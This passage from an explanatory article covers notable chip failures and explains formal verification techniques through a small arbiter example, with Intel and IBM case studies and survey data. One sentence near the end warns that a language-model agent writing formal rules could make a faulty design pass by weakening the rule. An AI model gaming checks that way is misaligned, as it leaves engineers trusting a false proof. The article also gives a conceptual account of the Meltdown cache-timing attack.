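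The recall also gave managers a figure to weigh against the cost of checking. A week's pay for 50 engineers, about $0.24 million in the earlier example, is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a $475 million loss by 0.05 percentage points. O'Leary cites a 2003 analysis that estimated a similar flaw would by then cost Intel $12 billion, because the company was selling so many more chips. To avoid a loss of that size, the same week's pay would be worth spending if it lowered the chance by 0.002 percentage points.

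## What have later chip failures shown about the limits of verification?

After the division bug, Intel began proving its arithmetic circuits correct, but most of the chip failures that later made news had little to do with arithmetic. Some were errors in other parts of the logic. Others came from transistors that wore out early, behaviour that the specification did not rule out, or defects in individual chips whose design was correct.

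### Logic errors

In late 1997 an anonymous message on a Linux discussion group described a four-byte instruction that froze any Pentium. Collins explains in *The Pentium F00F Bug* that this alarmed people who ran shared computers because any user could run the instruction and freeze the machine for everyone until someone restarted it.

The instruction compares eight bytes in memory with a value inside the processor. If a program names one of the processor's own storage cells instead of a place in memory, the instruction is invalid. The processor should then look up the address of the operating system's error handler and jump to it, so the operating system can stop the program. The Pentium did this correctly unless the instruction had a "lock" prefix, which reserves the connection to memory until the processor has read a value and written one back. With the prefix, the chip kept the connection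 reserved while it looked up the error handler. It never wrote anything back, so it hung.

Commercial software does not contain this instruction, according to Intel's notice, which Aleph One (1997) reposted in *Pentium processor invalid instruction erratum*. Testing may have missed the flaw because a test generator that produces only valid programs would never try an invalid instruction. Eight of the 4.3 billion possible four-byte sequences trigger the flaw, so a test using purely random bytes would hit one about once in 537 million tries. An engineer who thought of the case could have covered it with eight short tests, but the cache would have had to be on, because Collins found that the chip didn't hang with it off.

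Intel announced a workaround within a week. In one version, the operating system marks the memory that holds the handler's address as read-only. The bug makes the processor treat its own lookup of that address as a write, so it reports a different error instead of hanging.

AMD's 2007 flaw depended on timing. It affected two four-core processors, the Phenom for desktops and the related Barcelona for servers. A processor uses tables in memory to translate the addresses in programs into physical ones, and it marks a table entry when a program uses or changes the memory that the entry describes. According to AMD's description, reproduced by the hardware news site TechPowerUp, the flaw lay in how a core updated these marks in its cache. AnandTech's *The "TLB Bug" Explained* describes how two cores could end up with different versions of data that should have been identical. The computer might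 then hang or, worse, corrupt data without warning.

AMD told customers about the flaw and released a firmware update that stopped the processor from looking for table entries in its cache. AMD expected this to slow the chip by about 10%, but bit-tech's *AMD's Phenom TLB errata benchmarked* (2007) reports that independent tests found an average loss of 13.8% to nearly 20%. An AMD employee first said users could turn the workaround off, but AMD then corrected this and asked motherboard makers to leave out the switch, according to The Tech Report (2007). Corrected chips reached reviewers in March 2008.

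In 2014 Intel had to disable a whole feature, transactional memory, which it had introduced with its Haswell processors. Programs that run on several cores usually lock shared data so that only one core can change it at a time. Transactional memory let cores proceed without the lock. *Intel Disables TSX Instructions* (Cutress, 2014) explains that the processor checked whether another core had interfered, and if so it discarded the work and repeated it with the lock. In its erratum, quoted by aurel32 in *Intel about to disable TSX instructions?*, Intel said only that "a complex set of internal timing conditions and system events" could make the system unpredictable.

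A developer outside Intel found the flaw, reportedly while working on a diploma thesis in Athens. Intel issued microcode that switched the feature off, and corrected the design in a later version of the next processor generation. In 2018 Intel disclosed another problem with the feature in its Skylake processors and again used microcode to restrict it.

Chipmakers still find logic errors in chips that have been on sale for years. In May 2026 AMD's *CPU OP Cache Corruption* disclosed that processors from its 2019 Zen 2 generation could execute wrong instructions with more privileges than the running program should have. An attacker might use this to take control of the computer. AMD found the flaw itself, and firmware updates for some of the affected desktop chips had been available since October 2025. In late November 2026 Intel disclosed in an erratum that when two programs share a core on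 its Raptor Lake processors, one can be held up while the other runs slow instructions. TechPowerUp's *Intel Confirms Hyper-Threading Flaw Across Multiple CPU Generations, No Fix Planned* reports that Intel won't correct the silicon, though it says a firmware workaround may be possible.

The faulty random-number instruction in AMD's Zen 5 processors, described earlier, was much easier to trigger. Anvin (2025), in *Disable RDSEED on AMD Zen5 Turin because of an error*, quotes the report by Gregory Price, the Linux developer who proposed disabling the instruction. Price ran two tasks on each core, one that continuously requested random numbers and one that helped fill about 90% of the computer's memory. More than a tenth of the results that the chip marked as successful were zero. A random 16-bit number should be zero about once in 65,536 tries, and a random 32-bit number about once in 4.3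 billion.

### Circuits that wear out

RTL simulation can't show that a transistor is receiving too much voltage and will slowly deteriorate. Engineers look for such problems by using circuit-level models and by running physical chips at high temperature and voltage. These checks missed two of Intel's most expensive or longest-running problems since 1994.

In January 2011 Intel stopped shipping Cougar Point, a support chip that connected its newest processors to disk drives and other devices. *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Shimpi, 2011) reports an explanation from Steve Smith, an Intel vice president. One transistor in the circuit that supplied a clock signal to four of the six disk connections had a very thin insulating layer, and Intel had set the transistor's voltage too high. Current leaked through the layer, and in some chips the leak grew until the connections failed.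 The transistor was left over from an earlier design and no longer did anything useful.

Intel's 6-series chipset had passed all of Intel's qualification tests and those of the computer makers, including tests at high temperature and voltage (Shimpi, 2011, *Intel Discovers Bug in 6-Series Chipset*). Customers began to report failures after Intel had built more than 100,000 chips. Intel then reproduced the fault with longer stress tests, and expected 5% to 15% of the chips to develop it within three years.

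A failure rate like that is hard to detect in a small sample. Suppose a company runs 100 chips for 1,000 hours under normal conditions. If the chips fail at a constant rate that adds up to 5% over three years, the company has an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the rate adds up to 15%, the chance is 46%. The real chances would be lower for a fault like this one, because the leak grows with age and few chips fail early. Intel had also introduced the mistake in a revision, so testing earlier versions for longer would not have revealed it.

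Intel made a simple change to a metal layer of the chip to cut off the transistor's voltage. But that helped only new chips, and computer makers had to repair or replace motherboards that had the old ones. Intel estimated that repairs and replacements would cost $700 million and expected to lose $300 million of revenue in the first quarter. The press added these together and reported a billion-dollar loss, which overstates the damage because lost revenue is not the same as lost profit, and Intel did not expect revenue for the full year to change much.

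The Raptor Lake problem of 2024 also involved a clock circuit, but here the chip's microcode helped to wear it out. Intel found that a circuit distributing the clock signal inside each core aged quickly at high voltage and temperature. As it aged, the fraction of each clock cycle that the signal spent high drifted. The processor then needed a higher voltage to work reliably, and computers became unstable.

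Intel identified four situations that could cause this damage. Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel recommended. One microcode algorithm let certain processors run at high speeds when they were already hot, and another requested high voltages too often and for too long. Microcode and firmware could also request too much voltage when the computer was idle or lightly used.

Intel released microcode updates in June, August and September 2024. The August update limited voltage requests to 1.55 volts. Intel described it as preventive, for processors that did not yet show symptoms, because the effects of high voltage accumulate. Customers with unstable processors had to contact the seller or Intel. Intel later issued a fourth update after reports involving computers that had run for days under light load. Stress tests usually keep a processor busy, which would not reproduce those conditions.

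Ordinary logic checks could have caught part of this failure. Engineers can test whether microcode ever requests more than a stated voltage. But they have to know which voltage is safe over several years, which depends on how the transistors age.

### Meeting the specification and still leaking secrets

Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers made public in January 2018, are ways of stealing data from processors that calculate everything correctly. They exploit the way processors start some instructions before confirming that the program needs the results and is allowed to have them. If it doesn't need them or isn't allowed to have them, the processor discards the results and continues as if the instructions had never run.

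Suppose a malicious program tries to read a secret number between 0 and 255 from memory that belongs to the operating system. On a vulnerable chip, the processor may fetch the number before it has finished checking permission. The program's next instruction uses the number to choose one of 256 entries in a table, and the processor loads that entry into its cache. Then the permission check fails, and the processor discards the results of both steps. The program never receives the secret directly, but the table entry stays in the cache. By timing reads of all 256 entries, the program can identify the cached one, because it loads fastest, and that entry's position in the table is the secret number.

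In a Spectre attack, the attacker gets the processor to guess wrongly which instructions come next in another program, so that the program reads data it would normally leave alone. As with Meltdown, this leaves traces in the cache that the attacker can use to work out the data.

A processor's specification defines what its storage cells and memory must contain after each instruction, but generally not how long an instruction may take or what may remain in the cache. A reference model written from that specification would therefore match the design at every step of the example above. The team could run the attack itself as a test, reach 100% coverage and see every check pass.

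To catch the leak, engineers would need to run the same program twice with different secrets and check that nothing the program could observe, including timing, differed between the runs. They would probably do this only if someone had made secrecy a requirement. That requirement is hard to write because much of a processor's speed comes from making recently used data faster to reach. Banning every timing difference would rule out a lot of useful hardware, so designers have to decide which differences are acceptable.

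Warren's *Intel processor security flaw bug response* reports that in January 2018 Intel denied that a security problem in its processors came from a "bug" or a "flaw", or was unique to its own chips. The denial of a bug or flaw was right in a narrow sense. AMD defines an erratum as a deviation from the product's specification, and Intel uses the word in much the same way, so a chip that leaks secrets without breaking its specification has no erratum. Its owner still has a security problem, and Microsoft and the Linux developers had to redesign their operating systems' kernels to contain it. Intel said that the resulting slowdown depended on the work the computer was doing.

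Researchers have kept finding variants of Spectre. SecurityWeek reports that a team at VU Amsterdam discovered three new classes of Spectre attack and two new hardware flaws in Intel processors. The team's demonstrations could read the operating system's memory fast enough to copy an encryption key in well under a second. Intel issued microcode updates and advice to programmers. When other researchers reported a timing leak in AMD's Ryzen processors, AMD replied that its existing Spectre guidance already covered it. Programmers who write software for these chips therefore now do much of the work of keeping data secret.

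### Defects in individual chips

In 2021 engineers at Google and Meta reported that some processors in their data centres occasionally gave wrong answers without any sign of error. The designs were correct, but these chips had manufacturing defects that every test had missed. According to tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026), such a core may fail only when a certain instruction operates on certain numbers at a certain temperature. Google traced corrupted encryption keys and damaged database indexes to these cores, and in some cases the cores had caused software to delete data still in use.

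The main example in Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) is a database with missing rows. Engineers traced the loss to the step that decompresses stored files, where a defective processor had returned zero for a simple calculation. Meta found silent errors in about one chip in a thousand, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*, and attributed them to the silicon, not to cosmic rays or other radiation.

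Google later published a similar rate. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres have a defect that manufacturing tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million produce silent errors. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of computer, and newer types were not clearly better. These are minimum figures, because Google's own tests also miss some defective chips.

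Manufacturers rarely test a chip for more than a few minutes because longer tests would cost too much. But even longer factory tests would not find every defect. Of the defective chips that Google sent back for analysis, 29% failed tests that they had passed when new. Google chose unusual cases for this analysis, so the percentage may not hold for all its defective chips.

Most of the defects are therefore found after a machine has started work. Among defective machines of one widely used server type, Google found 12% by testing them before they went into service, 29% through later tests, and 49% by investigating crashes and other suspicious events. Checks built into the software running on the machines caught the remaining 10%. Meta (2022) reports that short tests run alongside its machines' normal work found 70% of the faults within 15 days, while tests on machines that were out of service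 took about six months to find as many. Only the out-of-service tests found the other 30%.

A defective chip doesn't fail often. The median AI chip that Google knew to be defective produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. But AI companies train large models on many thousands of chips. If one chip in 1,000 is defective, a cluster of 100,000 will contain about 100 defective chips. At the median rate, they would together produce about two wrong outputs a day.

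Many of those errors look like ordinary numbers. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used more than three million computer hours to simulate defects in an Nvidia data-centre chip. Only about 1% of the silent errors produced an infinity or an invalid number, which software could easily detect. Standard tests also miss many defective chips. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), by Ziming Zhou, Xin Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports that these tests missed over 60% of the defective chips the team encountered while training language models. The team studied 23 defective chips in detail and found that errors often began as the chips aged and depended heavily on the data being processed.

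Nobody knows the true rate of silent errors. An article in Computer Architecture Today calls measuring it a contradiction in terms, because the errors that matter most go unnoticed. Companies could catch many silent errors by doing each calculation twice on separate circuits, but that would take far more silicon and energy.

### Which failures would more checking have prevented?

Famous failures are a biased sample of what goes wrong with chips. *intel pentium processor* (2008), a copy of an Intel notice, lists the 1997 lock-up as erratum 81 for the Pentium, and most of the other errata on that list never made news. Flaws are more likely to become famous if outsiders can reproduce them, they affect popular products, or they cost the maker a lot of money. Flaws that engineers corrected before tape-out rarely become public. The famous cases therefore show what kinds of failure are possible,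 but not how common each kind is. Surveys of respins cover a wider range of projects.

In the table, a dash means that the maker's statement gives no cost.

| Failure | Cause | Remedy | Cost according to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium lock-up, 1997 | Memory stays locked after an invalid instruction | Change to operating systems | – |
| AMD Phenom, 2007 | Cores disagree about shared data | Firmware, then a corrected chip | About 10% of speed |
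| Intel Haswell, 2014 | Timing error in transactional memory | Feature switched off | – |
| AMD Zen 5, 2025 | Random-number instruction reports failure as success | Microcode and firmware | – |
| Intel Cougar Point, 2011 | Too much voltage on an unneeded transistor | Replacement | $700 million, plus $300 million of revenue in one quarter |
| Intel Raptor Lake, 2024 | Clock circuit ages at high voltage | Microcode, which can't undo damage | – |
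| Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 | Discarded work leaves traces in the cache | Operating systems, microcode and other software | Slowdown that depends on the task |
| Silent errors, reported 2021 | Defects in individual chips | Repeated testing and replacement | Google replaces about 0.5% of chips for missed defects of all kinds |

Of these flaws, the one in Zen 5 is the most likely to have been caught by more of the same checking, because it appeared often under heavy load and a test only had to count zeros. Longer random tests might also have exposed the Phenom and Haswell flaws, but neither company published how often they occurred, so outsiders can't work out how much longer the tests would have needed to be. An invalid instruction triggered the Pentium lock-up, so more tests with valid programs would not have found it, but eight tests with that instruction could have been enough.

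Intel could probably have found the Cougar Point fault by stress-testing more chips of the final version for longer, because that is how it eventually reproduced the fault. Even a great deal of extra testing would have cost less than the $700 million repairs. Finding the Raptor Lake fault would have required more varied tests, including long periods of light use, and a better understanding of how the chip's clock circuit aged.

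No amount of checking against the existing specification would have revealed Meltdown or Spectre. More thorough design checks would not have prevented the silent errors either, because the design was correct. Longer factory tests would catch some of the defective chips, but data-centre owners would still have to keep testing for defects that develop later.

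## How does formal verification work on a chip?

A formal verification tool takes a chip design and a rule the design should obey, and returns either a proof that the rule holds for every allowed input or a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule. Sometimes it runs out of memory or time and returns neither. The main techniques differ in how they avoid trying inputs one by one. A circuit small enough to check by hand shows how most of them work.

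### An arbiter with two clients

Suppose two blocks of a chip, A and B, share a connection to memory that only one of them can use at a time. A circuit called an arbiter decides which one can use it by giving that block a grant. In each clock tick, A and B can each send a request, and the arbiter has two storage cells that record which block holds a grant. The rule is that A and B never both hold a grant in the same tick.

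Engineers call this rule mutual exclusion. Abraham's *Verification of SoC Designs* (2010) uses it as an example of a property that engineers can write in a special language for a tool to check. Real arbiters are much larger. *Formal Verification of a Pervasive Interconnect Bus System in a High-Performance Microprocessor*, by Le, Glökler and Baumgartner, describes proofs about a PowerPC processor's test and debug bus, including its arbiter, which simulation could not cover well enough.

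Write rA and rB for the requests and gA and gB for the grants, each of which is 1 or 0. The designer's logic is:

next gA = rA AND (gA OR NOT gB)

next gB = rB AND (gB OR (NOT gA AND NOT rA))

A client keeps its grant for as long as it keeps requesting, and when the connection is free, A goes first. Two cells allow four states, and the table shows what follows each state for each combination of requests:

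| Grants now | No requests | A requests | B requests | Both request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | A | B | A |
| A | None | A | None | A |
| B | None | None | B | B |
| Both | None | A | B | Both |

The arbiter starts with no grants. The first row shows that it can reach only "None", "A" and "B" from there. The rows for "A" and "B" lead back to the same three states, so the search is complete. The arbiter could stay in "Both" if it got there, but none of the states it can reach lead to "Both". After looking at 12 entries, the tool has proved the rule for request sequences of any length. This kind of search is called model checking.

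Now suppose the designer decides that A is urgent and shortens the first line to "next gA = rA". If A and B both request from the start, A gets the grant and B waits, so the most obvious test still passes. But the tool finds this counterexample:

| Tick | A requests | B requests | A has a grant | B has a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | – | – | Yes | Yes |

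B requests the connection alone and gets it. A then requests it and gets a grant at once, while B keeps its grant because it is still requesting. An engineer can replay these ticks in simulation and see which line of the design is wrong.

### Model checking with decision diagrams

Most blocks have far too many states to list, so model checkers describe a set of states with one formula. For example, "NOT (gA AND gB)" describes the arbiter's three reachable states. Many tools store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are like flowcharts that test one variable at a time and merge any branches that continue in the same way. If the order of the variables is fixed, two formulas that mean the same thing always have the same diagram, so the tool can immediately detect when the search has stopped finding new states.

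The size of a diagram can depend enormously on that order. A diagram that checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal needs 98 boxes if it compares the first bits, then the second bits, and so on. If it tests all of one number before the other, it needs about 13 billion boxes, because it must keep a separate branch for every value of the first number. No order keeps the diagram small for multiplication.

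Baumgartner (2006), in *Integrating FV Into Main-Stream Verification*, says the method tends to run out of memory above a few hundred storage cells. A queue with eight places for 64-bit items has 512 cells for the items alone. Tools therefore shrink the design first, for example by cutting out some logic and letting the signals it produced take any value. A rule that holds for every value also holds for the real ones. But if the rule fails, the counterexample may be impossible in the full design, in which case the tool has to put some of the logic back and try again.

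### Satisfiability solvers, bounded search and induction

A satisfiability solver takes in a logical formula and gives back values that make it true, or establishes that there are none. To use one on a circuit, software makes a copy of the logic for each clock tick and connects each copy to the next. For the flawed arbiter, working through two copies shows that both clients hold a grant in tick 2 if

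NOT (rA in tick 0) AND (rB in tick 0) AND (rA in tick 1) AND (rB in tick 1)

There are 16 possible combinations of requests in those two ticks, and only the one in the counterexample makes the formula true.

This is a bounded search because it covers a fixed number of ticks. If the solver finds nothing in 50 ticks, the rule could still fail in the 51st, so bounded search is mainly a way to find bugs. Schubert reports that Intel's engineers also used it to correct badly stated rules before attempting a full proof. To reach later ticks, IBM simulated a design for a long time and then started an exhaustive search from the state the simulation reached.

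A solver can cover all future ticks by induction. It has to show that the starting state obeys the rule, and that no state that obeys the rule leads to one that breaks it. The correct arbiter meets the second condition. If both clients will hold a grant in the next tick, both must be requesting now. Because A is requesting, B can hold a grant in the next tick only if it holds one now. Because B holds one now, A can hold a grant in the next tick only if it also holds one now. So the rule can fail in the next tick only if it fails in this one.

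Induction often fails even when the rule is true. Suppose the designer adds a third cell, "busy", to record whether either client holds a grant:

next gA = rA AND (gA OR NOT busy)

next gB = rB AND (gB OR (NOT busy AND NOT rA))

next busy = next gA OR next gB

This arbiter behaves exactly like the first one, but the solver will consider a state that the arbiter can never reach, in which B holds a grant and busy is 0. The rule about grants doesn't exclude that state, and from it A could get a grant too.

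An engineer can solve the problem by adding an invariant, another fact that is always true. Here the invariant is that busy is 1 exactly when a client holds a grant, and the solver can prove it together with the original rule. Alternatively, the solver can assume that the rule has held for two ticks in a row instead of one. That works here because no earlier state leads to the troublesome state, but Baumgartner warns that other designs may need an impractically large number of ticks.

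Finding invariants for a real processor takes a lot of skill. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues call it "something of a black art" in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009). Language models may help. *CIll* (2026) uses them to propose invariants, guided by the states on which induction failed. A wrong suggestion does little harm, because the solver still has to prove each proposed invariant.

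### Equivalence checking

An equivalence checker takes in two versions of a design. It gives back a proof that they compute the same thing, or an input for which they differ. Synthesis software might, for example, turn the arbiter's first line into

next gA = NOT (NOT rA OR (gB AND NOT gA))

The checker looks for values of rA, gA and gB that give different results in the two versions. None of the eight combinations does.

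If both versions have the same storage cells, the checker can compare the logic in front of each cell separately, without exploring the states. A chip with a million cells becomes a million problems, most of them small, so equivalence checking works on whole chips. *Formal Hardware Verification* (Seger, 2015) reports that Intel ran 100% of a design through equivalence checking before tape-out, and that every design engineer could use it.

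However, Baumgartner explains that requiring the cells to match forced IBM's designers to write RTL code that resembled the final circuit, with duplicated storage and with arithmetic split up to meet timing limits, and that such code is harder to check against its specification. Sequential equivalence checking removes this requirement by comparing the outputs of the two versions over time, which takes more computation. Paruthi's *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification* describes how designers of IBM's POWER7 processor used this method to show that a change made for speed or power had not altered the chip's behaviour, so that they didn't have to rerun long simulations.

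Because synthesis copies a designer's mistakes into the gates, an equivalence checker would have approved the flawed arbiter.

### Symbolic simulation and theorem proving

Symbolic simulation runs a design on inputs that can be variables instead of numbers, and returns formulas for the outputs. An ordinary simulator needs four runs to test every addition of two one-bit numbers. In an example from O'Leary, the engineer enters the variables p and q, and a single run returns "p AND q" for the carry and a formula for the sum that equals 1 when exactly one of p and q is 1. The tool then compares these formulas with the specification.

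In Intel's tools, a signal can also have the value X, for "unknown". Suppose B holds the arbiter's grant and is still requesting. A run with A's request set to X gives 0 for A's next grant and 1 for B's, so it covers both possible values of A's request without a variable. Setting irrelevant signals to X keeps the formulas small, but if the engineer sets too many, the result is also X and proves nothing.

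Gerth estimated in 2001 that this method could handle about 8,000 storage cells if the design had little control logic, compared with about 400 for model checking. Each run covers a fixed number of ticks, which suits arithmetic circuits because most of their operations finish after a known time.

A full multiplier is still too much for one run, so Intel's engineers split it into stages. The circuit O'Leary describes first rewrites one of the numbers, B, as a series of digits d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, each worth 2ᵏ times as much as the one before. It then multiplies the other number, A, by each digit and adds up the results. Symbolic simulation can check each stage separately:

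B = d₀ + d₁ × 2ᵏ + d₂ × 2²ᵏ + …

Pₙ = A × dₙ for each digit

result = P₀ + P₁ × 2ᵏ + P₂ × 2²ᵏ + …

Substituting the second line into the third and factoring out A gives A × (d₀ + d₁ × 2ᵏ + …), which is A × B.

That last step is school algebra, but an engineer could easily overlook a digit or a special case, so Intel checks it with a theorem prover. A theorem prover takes a statement and a proof of it, and confirms that every step follows. A person usually has to work out most of the proof first, which is the hard part. The proof can cover numbers of any length, so the number of states doesn't limit a theorem prover the way it limits a model checker.

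*An Industrially Effective Environment for Formal Hardware Verification*, by Seger, Jones and colleagues, describes Intel's Forte system, which combines symbolic simulation with a theorem prover. O'Leary, Kaivola and Melham write in *Relational STE and Theorem Proving for Formal Verification of Industrial Circuit Designs* that most proofs of this kind need to be split up. For example, to add two fractional numbers, a circuit first shifts one of them to line up the digits. Gerth's colleagues ran a separate simulation for each size of shift, then used the theorem prover to confirm that the simulations covered every case.

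### What limits a proof

Splitting a proof into pieces takes a lot of work, and the pieces may have to change whenever the design does. Schubert describes a rule about the Pentium 4's instruction scheduler that engineers had to break into hundreds of smaller ones. A rule about the memory unit took 12 person-quarters (three years of one person's work) to prove. With a newer form of symbolic simulation, engineers needed 5 person-quarters on a later version of the chip and 1.5 on the next, though by then they also had the earlier proof to learn from.

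Baumgartner considers the worst outcome to be when engineers spend months writing a formal specification and then find that the tool can't handle it. In 2006 he said no technique had come close to proving a whole processor correct if it was like IBM's POWER4, which had 1.5 million lines of code. Seger wrote in 2015 that designs were still growing faster than the capacity of formal tools.

A proof about one block also depends on assumptions about its surroundings. If an engineer checking the flawed arbiter assumes that A never requests while B is requesting, the counterexample disappears and the tool proves the rule, although the arbiter is still flawed. If the assumptions contradict each other, no input satisfies all of them and the tool can "prove" anything. Intel and IBM turned their assumptions into checks that ran during simulation. On the Core i7, these checks led engineers to correct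 many of the assumptions, so the proofs relied partly on simulation.

Engineers may also forget to state a rule. An arbiter that never grants a request still satisfies mutual exclusion. Even the correct arbiter has a problem that mutual exclusion doesn't cover. If B requests constantly and A requests every second tick, A gets every grant and B waits forever. To find this problem, the engineer has to add a rule that every continuing request is eventually granted. The counterexample is then a loop in which B is never served. Paruthi reports that IBM developed a reusable method for exposing this kind of starvation in complex arbiters.

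The same limit applies to security. After Meltdown and Spectre, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) used symbolic simulation to look for data leaks in the part of Intel's processors that does the calculations. Intel had been proving those calculations correct for years, but the new check found previously unknown potential leaks.

Specifying a chip's correct behavior is often the largest job. Kaivola and colleagues started from two volumes of manuals for the instructions that programmers use, but many of the processor's internal operations had little documentation. Where the manuals leave a result undefined, the chip may still have to do what earlier chips did, because existing software depends on that behavior. O'Leary says the effort of describing a block's surroundings also limits the use of formal methods. By 2016 Intel had more than a million lines of specifications and proof scripts.

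Even so, a smaller company may be able to afford a formal verification team. Slobodová, Davis and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation* that the engineers need extensive training and that commercial tools are expensive, but say their own company, the processor maker Centaur, found a team affordable.

AI could reduce the work of writing rules. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) presents a language-model agent that turns English specifications into formal rules, then uses results from a proof tool to revise them over up to three rounds. This needs more care than generating invariants because the agent, like one that repairs failing tests, could make a faulty design pass by weakening the rule. Someone still has to compare the final rule with what the designers intended.

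### The Pentium 4 and IBM's processors

On the Pentium 4, Intel added proofs to a full programme of simulation. By tape-out its engineers had more than 10,000 proofs and had used them to find over 100 logic flaws, a little over 1% of all the flaws found. The engineers believed that about 20 of these would have escaped every other check before tape-out. One was the sticky-bit flaw in the multiplier. Another was in the adder, which signalled a carry for certain inputs when there was none.

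Schubert later reported about 14,000 specifications and 18 critical bugs. One bug could make the processor hang after a sequence of events lasting 21 ticks. It involved logic by several designers, none of whom could easily have foreseen the whole sequence. Before making the first chips, Intel had met its goal of proving the most critical quarter of the properties in two-thirds of the design, and it covered the remaining third afterward. By 2003, more than two years after the chip went on sale, nobody had found a design error in the areas Intel had proved. Engineers reused much of the work, and new proofs on later designs took less than half the original time.

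IBM got similar results when it applied model checking and equivalence checking to parts of about 40 components, including floating-point units, memory systems and control logic. Its engineers found more than 200 flaws, with at least one in almost every component. They estimated that simulation would have missed 15% of them. Nobody tested this estimate by running the simulations without the proofs, but some of the flaws had already gone undetected through one or two years of simulation.

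At both companies, then, engineers thought simulation would have caught at least four-fifths of the flaws that proofs found. The proofs were valuable because they also caught the rest, any one of which could have forced a respin. Baumgartner says many IBM projects estimated that formal verification had saved them a manufacturing round.

IBM later used proofs much more widely. Paruthi reports that formal verification found hundreds of bugs in POWER7, many of them very hard to find by other means. Specialists had previously done this work as a side activity, but on POWER7 the teams that verified each unit planned it alongside their simulations. Some designers also ran proofs on their own code before passing it on. When a physical chip failed in the lab, engineers used formal tools on the suspected block to recreate the failure and then prove that the fix worked.

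### Replacing simulation on the Core i7

Intel went further on its Core i7, its top processor when Kaivola and colleagues described the work in 2009. The engineers used proof as the main way to check the execution cluster, the part of each processor core that does the calculations. This cluster carries out more than 2,700 different microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor divides its instructions, and handles instructions from two programs at once. The team set out to prove the correctness of the calculations, the control logic, the stored settings and the paths that pass one result directly to the next operation.

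The project began with separate simulation and formal teams. During the design phase, Intel decided to wind down simulation of this cluster. Engineers still simulated it extensively in the early stages, when most bugs are easy to find, and did some stress testing. They dropped the largest part of the usual work, which is running random tests until they reach coverage goals. Intel continued to simulate the whole chip.

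Between five and eight people worked on the proofs at any time, for a total of about 20 person-years. That was similar to or slightly larger than a normal simulation team for one cluster. They reran a selection of proofs every night and all of them every week, which took a fraction of the computing that simulation would have needed. By tape-out, they had finished the proofs of the calculations and control logic, but not all of the others.

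The proofs missed five bugs that engineers later found by other means:

| Bug | Where engineers found it | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal when storing negative infinity from another unit | Silicon | Specification left this case open |
| Two programs set a mode at once and one setting is lost | Silicon | Proof not yet done |
| Wrong type of error for certain memory addresses | Silicon | Specification followed a faulty agreement with the memory cluster |
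| Wrong warning flag for some very small results | Whole-chip simulation | Code and specification both copied from an older chip |
| Reading certain constants spoils the next comparison | Whole-chip simulation | Proof not yet done |

In the two "not yet done" cases, a finished proof would probably have caught the bug. In the other three, the specification was wrong, so a proof against it would not have helped.

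Intel corrected the three silicon bugs before the chip was ready for volume production. Kaivola and colleagues say that fewer bugs reached silicon in the execution cluster than in any other. They don't give the other clusters' totals, and the execution cluster was unusually well suited to proof, so the comparison doesn't show that proof would have worked better than simulation elsewhere. But a team of ordinary size got results at least as good as Intel would have expected from simulation.

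Kaivola and colleagues argue that proof saves much work only if it replaces simulation. If a company does both in full, simulation finds most of the bugs first, and a thorough proof effort seems like a lot of work for the few that are left. Proving only some features of a block doesn't save much simulation either, because random tests still have to exercise those features to reach situations that nobody thought to list.

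Replacing simulation worked only because the formal team covered everything that simulation would have covered on the same section of the chip, and reported problems quickly enough for designers to act on them. The team could do this because Intel had been proving parts of this cluster correct since the Pentium Pro, and the engineers had reusable code and known strategies for most kinds of operation.

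Seger wrote in 2015 that Intel still used proof as its main check on the cluster before manufacture, and routinely proved all of the cluster's microinstructions, by then more than 3,000. He also listed control logic among the things that were still hard to specify accurately, and the other clusters have much more of it.

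## How widely have chipmakers adopted formal tools?

According to SemiWiki, 35% of chip projects in the 2022 survey used property checking, in which engineers write rules about a design and a tool tries to prove that the design follows them. The survey also found that 32% used automatic formal tools, which generate the rules themselves. Some projects used both, so the share using at least one was between 35% and 67%. These figures leave out equivalence checking, which is probably much more common.

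### Why the survey figures don't form one line

The published figures look like steady growth since 2007, but the surveys asked different questions and reached different people.

| Survey | Share of projects | What the figure counts | What limits comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 19% | Property checking, but perhaps also equivalence checking and automatic tools | Question open to misreading |
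| 2010 | 29% | The same | Same question, with many advanced projects in the sample |
| 2012 | About 32% | Property checking, automatic tools or both | New question that excludes equivalence checking |
| 2016 | Nearly 35% and about 20% | Property checking and automatic tools, separately | More very small designs in the sample |
| 2022 | 35% and 32% | The same | – |
| 2024 and 2026 | No figure in Siemens' summaries | – | New way of recruiting participants |

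In the mid-1990s, software companies began selling equivalence checkers as "formal verification". Siemens' *Part 11*, a post on the 2012 survey, explains that some participants may have said in answer to the early question that they used formal property checking when they only ran an equivalence checker. Foster therefore added the words "not equivalence checking" to the question in 2012 and asked about automatic tools separately. About 5% of participants used only automatic tools, which leaves roughly 27% for property checking. He warned that comparing these results with the earlier ones would not be meaningful.

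The 2010 figure is probably too high for a second reason, the sample's apparent bias towards advanced projects. Siemens' *Part 9* (2011) called the 53% rise since 2007 "amazing", but nearly every technique in the survey had jumped. The share of projects measuring code coverage, for example, went from 48% to 72%. In Siemens' *Epilogue* to the 2012 results, Foster concluded that the bias had made a popular verification language's growth look too fast before 2010 and too slow afterward. It likely distorted the growth of formal tools in the same way.

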